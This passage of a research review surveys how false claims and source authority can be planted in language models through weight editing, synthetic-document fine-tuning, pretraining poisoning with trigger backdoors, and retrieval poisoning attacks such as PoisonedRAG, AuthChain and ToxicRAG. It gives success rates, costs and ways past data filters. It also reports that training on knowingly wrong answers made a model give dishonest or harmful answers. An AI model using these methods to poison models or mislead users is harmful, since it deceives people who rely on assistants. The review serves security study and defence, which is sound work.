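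Adding one stereotype may have made the model less likely to answer "unknown" rather than more prejudiced in general. The bias score counts any definite answer as biased, and all the edits replaced an "unknown" with a definite answer. After the edit about secretaries, the model also named the husband when asked which spouse was abusive, which doesn't follow from a stereotype about women. These results show that an edit's effects can spread widely, but not that an attacker can choose where they spread.

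General test scores hardly moved. The table shows Llama3-8B's accuracy before editing and its average over five separate ROME edits that planted misinformation.

| Test | Before | After one edit |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.40% | 61.12% |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 35.81% | 35.24% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.60% | 99.56% |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.00% | 84.96% |

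The mathematics score looks too high for a model of this size that had to answer without showing its work, so that row deserves little weight. Broad tests would also rarely cover the one fact an attacker had changed. Edits that corrected errors produced similar scores, so the scores don't show whether an edit was malicious or helpful.

### Questions that need several steps

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) combined several datasets into a larger set of tests for malicious editing. On Llama3-8B, ROME raised the share of answers that matched the planted claim from 22.0% to 99.1%. But on questions the edit should not have affected, the model kept its original answer only 41.7% of the time. Meng and colleagues used a more lenient test, which required only that the true object remain more probable than the planted one.

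General scores again changed little after planted misinformation. Mao and colleagues' figures for biased edits are identical to Chen and colleagues', so they aren't an independent check.

The results most relevant to source deference come from questions that require the model to combine a planted claim with other facts. For example, if an edit makes the model place a company in Lisbon, its answer about which country's tax rules apply to the company should also change. The table gives results for Llama3-8B on questions with two or more steps. An answer counts as correct if it follows from the planted claim.

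| Method | Recalls the planted claim | Correct before editing | Correct after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 15.6% | 21.0% |
| MEMIT, which edits many facts at once | 92.0% | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| IKE, which puts the claim in the prompt | 55.9% | 13.8% | 30.1% |
| WISE | 100% | 13.3% | 47.9% |

ROME made the model recall every planted claim but barely improved its answers to questions that depended on them. Part of the reason may be that the model lacked other facts it needed. After the ROME edits, it answered only 59.4% of the individual steps correctly. If the steps were independent, it would complete a chain of three about 21% of the time, so the low score doesn't prove that the model can't reason with an edited fact. With IKE, the model did better on these questions although it recalled fewer of the planted claims, perhaps because a claim in the prompt is easier to reason from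 than one in the weights.

Mao and colleagues couldn't edit the weights of closed models such as GPT-4, so they put the claims in the prompt. GPT-4 reached 69.5% with a method designed for multi-step questions. DeepSeek-R1 reached 70.1% with one edited case at a time, but 46.0% with all 3,000.

Mao and colleagues also found that edits reflecting real changes in the world did better than invented ones, and they suggest that plausible claims are easier to plant. After ROME edits, Llama3-8B correctly answered 45.6% of the multi-step questions about real changes. But the questions about real changes may have been easier, because about three quarters of them had only two steps, compared with 38% of the questions about invented facts.

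### Why the consequences don't follow

Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a set of tests called RippleEdits and found that leading methods often failed to make these changes. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change weights made fewer than half of them across about 5,000 edits, and methods that use the prompt did better. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models did worst on two-step questions, and that accuracy generally falls as the number of steps grows. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and Hamada M., 2026) still found a gap of up to 24% between performance on edited facts and on facts that followed from them.

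*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) offers an explanation based on gradients, which also appeared in the account of implicit meta-learning. An edit to one fact tends to spread to another when their gradients point in similar directions. Because similar gradients don't always match logical connections, an edit may change unrelated facts and miss connected ones that should change.

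The model may also still be able to recover the old fact. *ThinkEval* (2025) introduces a stricter standard called deep editing. A fact is deep edited up to n steps if nobody can work out the old version from the model's remaining knowledge in n or fewer reasoning steps. For example, an edited model might name the clinic as the official authority on a disease but still identify the agency that licenses the clinic and approves the drugs it prescribes.

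*ChainEdit* (2025) describes a way to reduce these inconsistencies by using logical rules to work out what else should change and then editing those facts too. An editor can do this for a company's move to Lisbon because the consequences are known in advance.

### From an edited fact to an edited authority

Suppose the clinic's owner edits a model so that it names the clinic when asked for the official authority on a disease. The subject of this edit is the disease, so the edit takes effect when the model reads the disease's name. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so the owner would probably need a second edit, with the clinic as its subject, to change how the model treats a claim from the clinic.

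Even with both edits, the model would have to infer that the clinic is usually right about the disease, and so that its new claim about a dose is probably right. In Bayes' rule, the edit changes one prior, but deference requires a higher r, the reliability the model assigns to the clinic. ChainEdit's approach can't solve this problem, because nobody can list the claims the clinic will make next year.

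The results on multi-step questions suggest that most of this wouldn't happen automatically. Berglund and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment showed that a model can learn a description and rarely act on it. ROME's penalty on changes to "[subject] is a" also makes it harder for an attacker to get the model to treat the clinic as a different kind of institution.

There are also reasons to think the edit might have some effect. The edit about Pierre Curie changed what the model wrote about his colleagues and achievements, so an authority edit might lead the model to give the clinic other features of an official body. Schuster and colleagues found that models favour government agencies even when the agencies are fictional. If the edit made the model's internal representation of the clinic more like that of an agency, the model might favour the clinic too, without any explicit reasoning. Multi-step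 questions don't measure this kind of change in how the model processes the clinic's name.

In their main experiments, neither Chen and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues planted a claim about a source's authority and then gave the model new claims from that source. Indirect evidence suggests that such an edit would make the model call the clinic an authority when asked, but would have a weak or unpredictable effect on whether it believed the clinic. Editing also seems a poor way to plant even a single claim deeply, since Slocum and colleagues found that models held claims planted by editing less deeply than claims learned from synthetic documents.

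Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by editing the authority claim into one copy of an open model and a neutral fact, such as the year the clinic opened, into another, then giving both copies the tests of deference described earlier. If only the authority edit made the model more likely to accept the clinic's new claims, and it did not increase acceptance of a rival's claims as much, the edit would have created some deference to the clinic.

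## Planting claims through training documents

An edit to a few weights can make a model repeat a claim without inferring what follows from it. Synthetic document fine-tuning usually plants a claim more deeply, because the claim appears in thousands of training texts of different kinds, much as real facts do in pretraining data. Slocum and colleagues, who studied the method in detail, controlled the whole fine-tuning process. An attacker who can only publish documents controls far less of a model's training, so other experiments are a better guide to what he could achieve.

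### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The method starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. One description says that stock-market traders unconsciously prefer prices that fit the Fibonacci sequence. It names an invented discoverer, describes brain scans that explain the effect and mentions a hedge fund that profited from it. The remaining steps turn the description into training data:

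1. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
2. It thinks of particular documents of each kind and writes them in full, at about 500 tokens each.
3. It criticises and revises each document, mainly so that the document agrees with the description and supports the claim directly.
4. The researchers put a short marker in front of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
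5. They fine-tune an assistant to predict the text of this mixture, as in pretraining, but don't train it to predict the marker.

Without the marker and the web pages, the assistant often mentioned the planted claim when answering questions that had little to do with it. Adding them greatly reduced this side effect, but the assistant still acted on the claim when the marker was absent.

Slocum and colleagues normally planted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each. The synthetic documents for one claim cost about $80 to generate with the model they used most, or $16 with a cheaper one, so an attacker could easily afford them.

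The variety of the documents mattered more than their realism. When the researchers replaced the 40,000 documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the description, the model did about as well on direct questions about the claim but much worse on tasks that relied on the claim without asking about it directly. The model typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

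### Three measures of belief depth

A model may repeat a planted claim without using it in any other way. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth in three ways. They illustrate these with the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

Generality is how much the model uses the claim when the prompt doesn't mention it. To test this, the researchers asked the model for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

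A planted claim is robust if the model still treats it as true when challenged. In one test, the prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that asserted the claim. In a third, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

The third measure is how the model internally represents the planted claim. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to separate true from false statements about general knowledge. They then checked whether the probe classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false.

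In the first two groups of tests, another model classified each answer by whether it fitted the planted claim or the truth. The rates exclude answers that did not clearly fit either.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the best one. They also tried AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method that, like ROME, treats a layer as a store of keys and values. With the system prompts, the model used the claims in related tasks and the probe mostly classified them as true, but the model often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, though it may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence edits, which the method had trouble linking into a coherent story. Only the claims planted through documents generally withstood challenges, with exceptions that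 depended on how plausible the claims were.

### Which claims took hold

The researchers planted 24 false claims and sorted them into four classes by plausibility. They show most of the rates in graphs, so the table describes the pattern in words. Its last column refers to a stricter probe that they trained to tell planted falsehoods from true statements.

| Class | Example | After training on documents | Could the stricter probe detect the claims? |
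|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Accepted and defended | No |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Accepted and defended | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly accepted and defended | Yes |
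| Obvious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less use in practical tasks, and some claims gave way under challenge | Yes |

The success with recent events is less impressive because the untrained model already tended to favour the false version, in which the event hadn't happened. The true events were often surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. Across all 24 claims, the probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question still explained around 60% of the variation on most measures after training on 40,000 documents.

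Models trained on obvious falsehoods could behave inconsistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A tester could conclude that planting such a claim had worked or failed, depending on which question he asked.

The stricter probe's results are ambiguous too. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they hadn't planted. They trained a probe on 59 of these claims and had it classify the remaining one. The planted true claims were meant to stop the probe from simply detecting synthetic text. But the documents for false claims used words of surprise unusually often, and the researchers suspect that the probe picked up on this. Detection therefore doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claim.

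More time to reason didn't help the model reject the claims it had learned. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions with other things it knew. It changed its position on a claim while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. This may be because developers' training has given such models little reason to practise questioning what they know.

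### Warnings on the documents

Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every synthetic document. One version said that the document was written to make language models believe something false, and a longer version also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened models' belief in the obviously false claims but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones.

The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked it directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it readily answered that they were false. Apparently, it either didn't apply that judgement during training or applied it and learned the claims anyway.

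Another instruction did prevent the model from learning the claims. The researchers trained the model on conversations whose system prompt called the claims false and told it to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

These results seem to conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, in which a model learned less from definitions with an unreliable tag. There, other documents had contradicted the tag's earlier claims. Slocum's warnings only stated that the text was false, and nothing else in the fine-tuning data contradicted it. A bad track record may therefore have more effect on what a model learns than an explicit warning, though nobody has compared the two directly.

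A developer can't assume that labelling a page as satire or misinformation will stop a model from absorbing its claims. An article that debunks a claim is a different case, because most of it consists of arguments against the claim, whereas Slocum's documents gave one warning followed by text that supported the claim.

### Adding documents to pretraining

All of this happened in fine-tuning, where the planted documents made up half the data. A web publisher's pages would be a tiny part of the pretraining data, and the developer would then train the model further to make it an assistant.

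Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this situation in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by training models from scratch. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion weights, and each learned from 100 billion tokens of text. The researchers had replaced or supplemented 0.1% of that text with their own. Afterwards they turned the models into assistants with ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, followed by direct preference optimisation, the method Song and colleagues used on shop names.

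One of the researchers' attacks planted preferences between two things. They wrote 50 comparisons of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which the planted answer was always wrong, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. They worded each comparison as 50 different questions, put 40 of them into the training data as short dialogues with the planted answer, and kept 10 for testing.

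After the assistant training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues show the size of the increase only in graphs. When they asked the largest model whether Texas has a larger area than California, it said no and made up an area for each state. The attack needed no special phrase in the question, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject.

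The test was easier to pass than Slocum's. A planted comparison counted as successful if the model gave a higher probability to a sentence with the planted answer than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The test didn't show whether the model would use the claim in other reasoning or defend it.

It is also unclear how the attack would scale to larger training sets. If the 100 comparisons shared the poisoned text equally, each took up 0.001% of the training data, or about 1 million tokens. That is close to the smallest amount that worked for Slocum. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 100 million tokens for each claim, or 200,000 documents of the length Slocum used, if the share of the training data matters. If the absolute amount matters instead, 2,000 documents might be enough.

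### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried to find out whether poisoning depends on the share of training documents that are poisoned or on their number, but they studied a different kind of attack. They planted a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until it reads the trigger and then produces gibberish.

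The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, putting 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Larger models trained on more clean text, as they normally would. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the poisoned text made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. In smaller experiments that made a model switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

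A trigger is a phrase that hardly any other document contains, so the clean text doesn't train the model to continue it differently. But many honest documents contradict a false claim about vaccines or the capital of France, so success with a trigger doesn't show that 250 web pages are enough to change what a large model treats as true.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model learned to give each continuation of a phrase as often as its training documents did. With p poisoned documents and h honest ones, it would give the poisoned continuation with probability p / (p + h). The counts of honest documents below are invented, and the last column assumes they grow in proportion to the dataset.

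| What the 250 documents target | Honest documents | Probability of the planted text | The same with 20 times as much clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger phrase | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A fact about a rare disease | 50 | 83% | 20% |
| A well-known fact | 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Only the trigger is unaffected by more clean data. Real models don't simply count documents, and the failure with 100 documents shows that a lack of competition isn't enough. Still, the calculation explains why a fixed number of documents might work for a trigger but not for a widely documented fact. It also suggests that an attacker would do best with a subject few people write about, such as the clinic's rare disease.

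Souly and colleagues didn't put the models through assistant training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. In the experiments with German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

### True and false versions in competition

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how models respond to training documents that make competing true and false claims. They paired 52 well-established facts with false versions, such as that the tiger, rather than the cheetah, is the fastest-running animal. They wrote both versions in the style of news, encyclopedias, forums, academic papers and social media. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mixtures of the two, using continual pretraining, in which a developer updates a finished model by training it on newer text.

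| Share of documents with the false version | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% in the largest model |

According to the paper's abstract, the whole range from 50% to 100% changed over 55% of answers, but these figures contradict that. At 50%, roughly 30% of answers gave the false version and 25–35% gave neither, so the models still gave the true version somewhat more often, possibly because of what they had learned in pretraining. However, one internal measure already slightly favoured the false answers.

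Churina and colleagues found that models usually changed an answer abruptly, after a long period in which more false documents had made little difference. Under full poisoning, the change became visible after about 1,000 training steps. Based on the settings they describe, that is at most a million tokens for all 52 facts together, far less per fact than in Slocum's experiments. However, the models were smaller, and the tests mostly measured recall.

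Well-known, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that obscure misinformation was harder to inject through editing. This seems to count against the idea that a rare disease makes an easy target, but the researchers set the mixture of true and false documents themselves. That removed an advantage an attacker would have on the real web, where an obscure subject has fewer true documents to begin with.

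The training also damaged the models. Their scores on a common-sense test fell sharply, far more than after similar training without the false versions. When the researchers asked heavily trained models to justify their false answers, the explanations broke down into repetition and fragments. Some of the damage may have come from the narrow training data, which contained only statements about these few facts. People would probably notice an assistant that had deteriorated this much.

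### Side effects of training against what a model knows

Another kind of damage can appear when a model learns to give answers that it still represents internally as false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, none of which contained anything harmful. They then asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as dishonest or harmful ones. The share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics and over 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics.

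In a second experiment, the researchers changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent events whose true outcome the model already knew. They generated the false answers for training in two ways. In one, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. In the other, they gave it a description of a world where that outcome had happened, including its consequences. They removed the instructions and descriptions before fine-tuning, so the model trained only on questions and answers.

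For 11 of the 12 facts, training on answers written from a described world caused less misalignment than training on instructed falsehoods. A probe also showed that the described-world answers usually led the model to represent the false outcome as more true than the real one. Among the models trained on instructed falsehoods, misalignment was higher when the model still represented the true fact more strongly (correlations of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). This fits the explanation that asserting something while internally representing it as false causes the wider misalignment. But the two kinds of answers also differed in wording, and only twelve facts were tested.

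This makes an implausible claim riskier for the clinic's owner to plant. An assistant that learns to recite the claim without accepting it may start behaving badly on other subjects, which may lead its operator to investigate. A plausible claim set in a coherent story seems to take hold more deeply and cause less of this damage. Synthetic document fine-tuning also starts from a described world, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test it, so we don't know whether Slocum's models had similar problems.

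### What a web publisher could copy

None of these experiments matches a web publisher's position in every respect.

| Experiment | Planted text | What else the model read in the same training | Assistant training afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | Usually 40,000 documents per claim | An equal number of ordinary web pages | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 1 million tokens per comparison | 100 billion tokens of ordinary text | Yes |
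| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents for one trigger | Up to 260 billion tokens of ordinary text | No |
| Churina and colleagues | False versions of 52 facts | True versions of the same facts, except under full poisoning | No |

Zhang's experiment comes closest, but the researchers put their documents straight into the training data. A crawler would first have to collect a publisher's pages, and the pages would then have to pass the developer's filters. Zhang and colleagues argue that plain English dialogues about printers would get past most filters, which look for things like toxic language and stray web code. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested two safety filters on their false answers, and neither flagged more than 2.2% of any dataset.

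Duplicate removal might have been a bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues describe 4,000 training dialogues, many only a few dozen tokens long. If these alone filled the 100 million poisoned tokens, each must have appeared hundreds of times, and a developer who removed duplicates would have deleted most of the copies. Slocum and colleagues found that, for plausible claims, 2,000 documents repeated many times worked about as well as 40,000 different ones, but a publisher can't control how many times a model is trained on his pages.

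He could have a language model write thousands of different documents instead. They would be harder to recognise as copies, and Slocum's results suggest they would also plant the claim more deeply. He would still have to place them where a crawler collects them and a filter accepts them. If they were all on the clinic's own site, a developer could remove them by excluding one domain.

Wikipedia offers a way around some of these obstacles, because developers use it widely and trust it. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to land just before it is copied for training. Since Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the dataset Zhang and colleagues used, an attacker could poison up to about 0.27% of that dataset. But this total covers all subjects, so to use it all for one clinic, the owner would have to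 insert the clinic into thousands of unrelated articles, which editors and filters would probably notice.

Competing documents matter most for claims that many people have written about. Slocum's synthetic documents had to override what the model had already learned, but they came last in training, and few of the web pages mixed in with them would have mentioned the subject. A publisher's pages would instead be scattered through the pretraining data among honest writers' pages on the same subject, and the developer might collect corrections along with them.

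A publisher is therefore most likely to succeed with a plausible new claim on a subject that has little other coverage. If a clinic announces a trial result for a rare disease, almost nothing on the web may contradict it. Slocum's results on recent events suggest that a model would accept such a claim fairly readily if enough of the documents survived filtering. No experiment described here has shown a web publisher doing this to a large commercial model.

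### Planting many claims for one source

The owner might plant hundreds of claims, all attributed to the clinic, and hope that the assistant would start to trust the clinic in general. If the assistant then repeated every claim, that would show that the planting had worked, but not that the assistant trusted the clinic, because it could have learned each claim separately.

A model may learn a source's name along with its claim. When Slocum and colleagues asked the model trained on the Fibonacci claim to improve a trading program, it cited the invented discoverer and an invented Oxford institute as the basis for its plan. But the researchers didn't test whether it would believe a new claim from either of them.

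Whether many claims could build a source's reputation depends on whether they are independently confirmed. The reader in the earlier example thinks the clinic is equally likely to be right 99% of the time or half the time. Five independently confirmed claims would raise the probability of the 99% figure from 50% to about 97%. Five claims that the reader knows only from the clinic would leave it at 50%, because the reader has no other evidence that they are true.

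A model might not track that distinction. If the same claims had been planted in documents attributed to other sources, the clinic could gain credibility by agreeing with those documents, as the reliable tag did in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments. Sutradhar and Roger's marked field also gained its influence from documents that confirmed its claims.

Researchers could train one copy of a model on 500 claims attributed to the clinic and another on the same claims attributed to many publishers, then run the earlier tests of deference on both. If only the first copy became more likely to accept new claims from the clinic, and it did not become more likely to accept a rival's, the planted claims would have created deference to the clinic. If it accepted only new claims that resembled the planted ones, the owner would have changed the model's views on the disease rather than its trust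 in the clinic.

The owner could also plant one claim about the clinic itself, for example that its advice on the disease has always proved correct. Synthetic documents seem better suited to this than knowledge editing, because claims planted this way affect the model's reasoning several steps away. The same test would apply, using claims that none of the documents had mentioned.

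## Planting documents where a model searches

An assistant that searches the web reads new pages each time someone asks it a question, so the clinic's owner may not need to influence its training. He can publish a page this week and hope the assistant finds it when the father asks about his daughter's disease.

Researchers call this way of answering retrieval-augmented generation, and they usually study it with a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. A program called a retriever turns the question and each document into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning. It then picks the few documents, often five, whose numbers are closest to the question's, and the model reads them.

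### Two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, presented what they describe as the first attack of this kind. They set out two conditions for a planted document. The retriever has to pick it, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. In practice the second condition means that the document must prevail over the other documents in the context and over what the model learned in training. The chance of success is roughly a product:

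P(success) = P(document reaches the model) × P(model gives the planted answer, once it has read the document)

For example, suppose the owner publishes a page that recommends a certain dose. With invented numbers, the assistant might retrieve the page for 40% of parents' questions and follow its recommendation in half of those cases, a 20% chance of success. If he adds an endorsement from a medical body, the assistant might follow the recommendation 75% of the time it retrieves the page, and the chance rises to 30%. But the extra text could also make the page less similar to parents' questions. If the assistant then retrieved it for only 25% of them, the chance would fall to about 19%, slightly below the original 20%.

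Zou and colleagues found that an attack rarely works unless the retriever picks the planted text and the text influences the model's answer. The retriever always picked planted copies of the question itself, but the model then gave the attacker's answer only 2% to 6% of the time. The attack succeeded 1% to 2% of the time with text tuned only to influence the model, which the retriever never picked.

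Their own attack met both conditions. They planted five documents for each target question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer to between 91% and 99% of the questions. The retriever also passed five documents to the model, so the planted ones often filled the whole context. When the researchers raised that number, the context included genuine documents too, and the success rate fell. The high success rates therefore show that planted documents can reach a model, but they are much weaker evidence that a model will repeat one false document's answer when several true ones contradict it.

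The attacker doesn't always need to tune a document for the retriever. In HotpotQA, one of the three collections, Zou and colleagues' untuned false passages reached the model almost every time, and all the attacks succeeded. In MS-MARCO, a collection of web pages, 57% succeeded. An ordinary article about the clinic's dose might work if few other pages cover the subject.

### One document with an institution behind it

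Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, gave the attacker only one document per question, which had to compete with four others. Their method, AuthChain, builds a document that presents a chain of evidence covering everything the question mentions, then attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and gives a recent date.

They tested it on six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3), using 100 questions from each of three full collections. The table gives averages over the six models. The last column divides the success rate on Natural Questions, a collection built from Wikipedia, by the share of planted documents that reached the model.

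| Planted document | Success, HotpotQA | Success, MS-MARCO | Success, Natural Questions | Reached the model, Natural Questions | Success once it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, limited to one document | 59.5% | 44.8% | 56.2% | 97% | 58% |
| Evidence part only | 72.5% | 56.7% | 61.8% | 93% | 66% |
| Authority part only | 77.3% | 58.0% | 55.2% | 65% | 85% |
| Both parts | 87.0% | 81.5% | 77.8% | 94% | 83% |

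Adding the authority part to the evidence part raised the success rate by 18.4 percentage points on average. On Natural Questions, the authority part alone did no better than PoisonedRAG. The retriever missed it about a third of the time, but when it reached the model, it succeeded far more often than PoisonedRAG's document. The evidence part apparently helped mostly by getting the authority part retrieved. The last column is approximate, since a model can occasionally give the planted answer without reading the document.

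This comparison has a weakness, because a document with both parts also states the false answer more than once. Chang and colleagues kept more of the text fixed in another experiment. They took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents and changed the answer in genuine documents to a wrong one. They then made a second version of each altered document with authority signals, and mixed both kinds with correct documents. The figures are averages for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

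| Share of documents that were correct | Success of the altered documents | Success with authority signals |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 32.2% | 60.9% |
| Two thirds | 12.8% | 45.3% |
| Three quarters | 9.0% | 45.3% |

When three quarters of the documents were correct, authority signals made the attack five times as successful. The models had learned the right answer and most of the documents contained it, but they still gave the wrong one almost half the time. This fits the existing preference for institutional names, and it suggests that such a name can partly compensate when false documents are outnumbered.

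It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the institution, because the authority signals also included a recent date, and Chang and colleagues didn't test the two separately. A genuine recent date would be a good reason to prefer a document, since facts change. The researchers also counted an attack as successful whenever the planted answer appeared in the model's output, which could include answers that mentioned it only to reject it. Zou and colleagues used the same rule and compared its results with a count by hand. The two counts were usually close, though in one test of GPT-4 the success rate was 97% by the rule and 92% by hand.

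Rewording the question made little difference to AuthChain, but earlier conversation on the same subject weakened the attack. After three related exchanges, GPT-3.5 gave the planted answer 54% to 61% of the time, down from 74% to 90%. This may be because the conversation already contained support for the right answer.

Like any use of another source's name, this helps the attacker with one claim at a time and doesn't make the model defer to the attacker's own website.

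### A claimed consensus

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also planted one document per question, but presented the false answer as a change in accepted knowledge. Each document acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names authorities (15 by default) that supposedly agree on the new one.

Four models with 4 to 8 billion weights gave the planted answer to 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS-MARCO. The tests used much smaller collections than Chang and colleagues did. For Natural Questions, the retriever searched 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted documents, so almost half the collection was false. The MS-MARCO collection had 9,139 genuine passages, and planted documents reached the model for only 66% of the questions. Retrieval may have limited the success rate in that test, and a full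 collection of millions of documents could lower it further.

Lu and colleagues varied the number of authorities from 5 to 25 and found little difference. They didn't test a version with none, and they say the result doesn't establish that authority cues cause the model's trust.

CorruptRAG, an earlier attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), offers an indirect comparison. Like ToxicRAG, it plants one document per question and calls the old answer outdated, but it doesn't depend on a list of authorities. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the stronger version of CorruptRAG succeeded 73–77% of the time on Natural Questions, 55–63% on HotpotQA and 58–62% on MS-MARCO. Much of ToxicRAG's success may therefore come from presenting the claim as an update. Its remaining advantage could come from the authorities, the invented events or the length of the document.

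Even that advantage is uncertain. ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of the Natural Questions items in the main test but 71% in a separate comparison of retrievers, although both tests used Llama 3 8B, the same retriever and five documents in the context. This 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over any of the best competing attacks. Lu and colleagues report single runs, and the runs may have used different questions.

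A careful reader wouldn't find 25 endorsements in one document much more convincing than five, because all of them depend on whether the document is honest. If an unknown website is right 60% of the time, its claim should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, however many agencies it names. Treating 15 agencies as independent sources with the same reliability would multiply the odds by more than 400. The effect was flat between 5 and 25 endorsements, which suggests that models don't multiply endorsements in this way, although a few may already be enough to persuade them. Schuster and colleagues similarly found that adding a second name to a single table had much less effect than adding a second table.

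### Several attackers at once

More than one attacker will probably target the most valuable questions. For example, a rival clinic may publish its own pages about the same disease, and either clinic's pages may push the other's out of the model's context.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this by making seven published attack methods compete. In each round they chose a question and at least two attackers at random, and had each attacker promote a different wrong answer. They repeated each round with the answers swapped so no method gained from having an easier answer to promote.

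| Attack method | Success alone | Success in competition | Retrieval score alone | Retrieval score in competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PoisonedRAG, tuned to a known retriever | 84.2% | 12.3% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| PoisonedRAG, without that knowledge | 73.8% | 7.6% | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 10.6% | 0.99 | 0.16 |

A retrieval score of 1 means that the retriever returned all of the attacker's documents. Success rates had to fall somewhat, because a question normally gets one answer, so four equally good attackers could each win only a quarter of the time. But the scores show that most methods failed at the first condition, getting their documents retrieved. PoisonedRAG's documents were as persuasive as before, but the model hardly ever read them because the retriever rarely returned them.

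The ranking also changed when attacks competed directly. PoisonedRAG without knowledge of the retriever did much better than AdvDecoding when each was tested alone, but consistently lost to it in direct competition. Chen and colleagues conclude that when resources are limited, getting documents retrieved matters most. GASLITE was especially good at this. Its documents were also persuasive, since it stayed ahead when the researchers guaranteed each method one document in the context.

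An attacker who can see a competitor's documents may have a large advantage. The ContentPoison method never succeeded when its documents were planted before those of another method, CorpusPoison, but it succeeded 40% of the time when they were planted afterwards. Anyone can read what a rival has published on the web, so the advantage there probably goes to whoever keeps updating their pages.

When attackers compete, each is less likely to succeed, but the assistant may still give the father one of their answers instead of the right one.

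### Limiting the influence of one document

One defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer separately from each document and then combines the answers. A false document among five affects only one of the five answers, however many institutions it names. This should work well against an attack that plants a single document, as AuthChain does, but neither Chang and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested RobustRAG.

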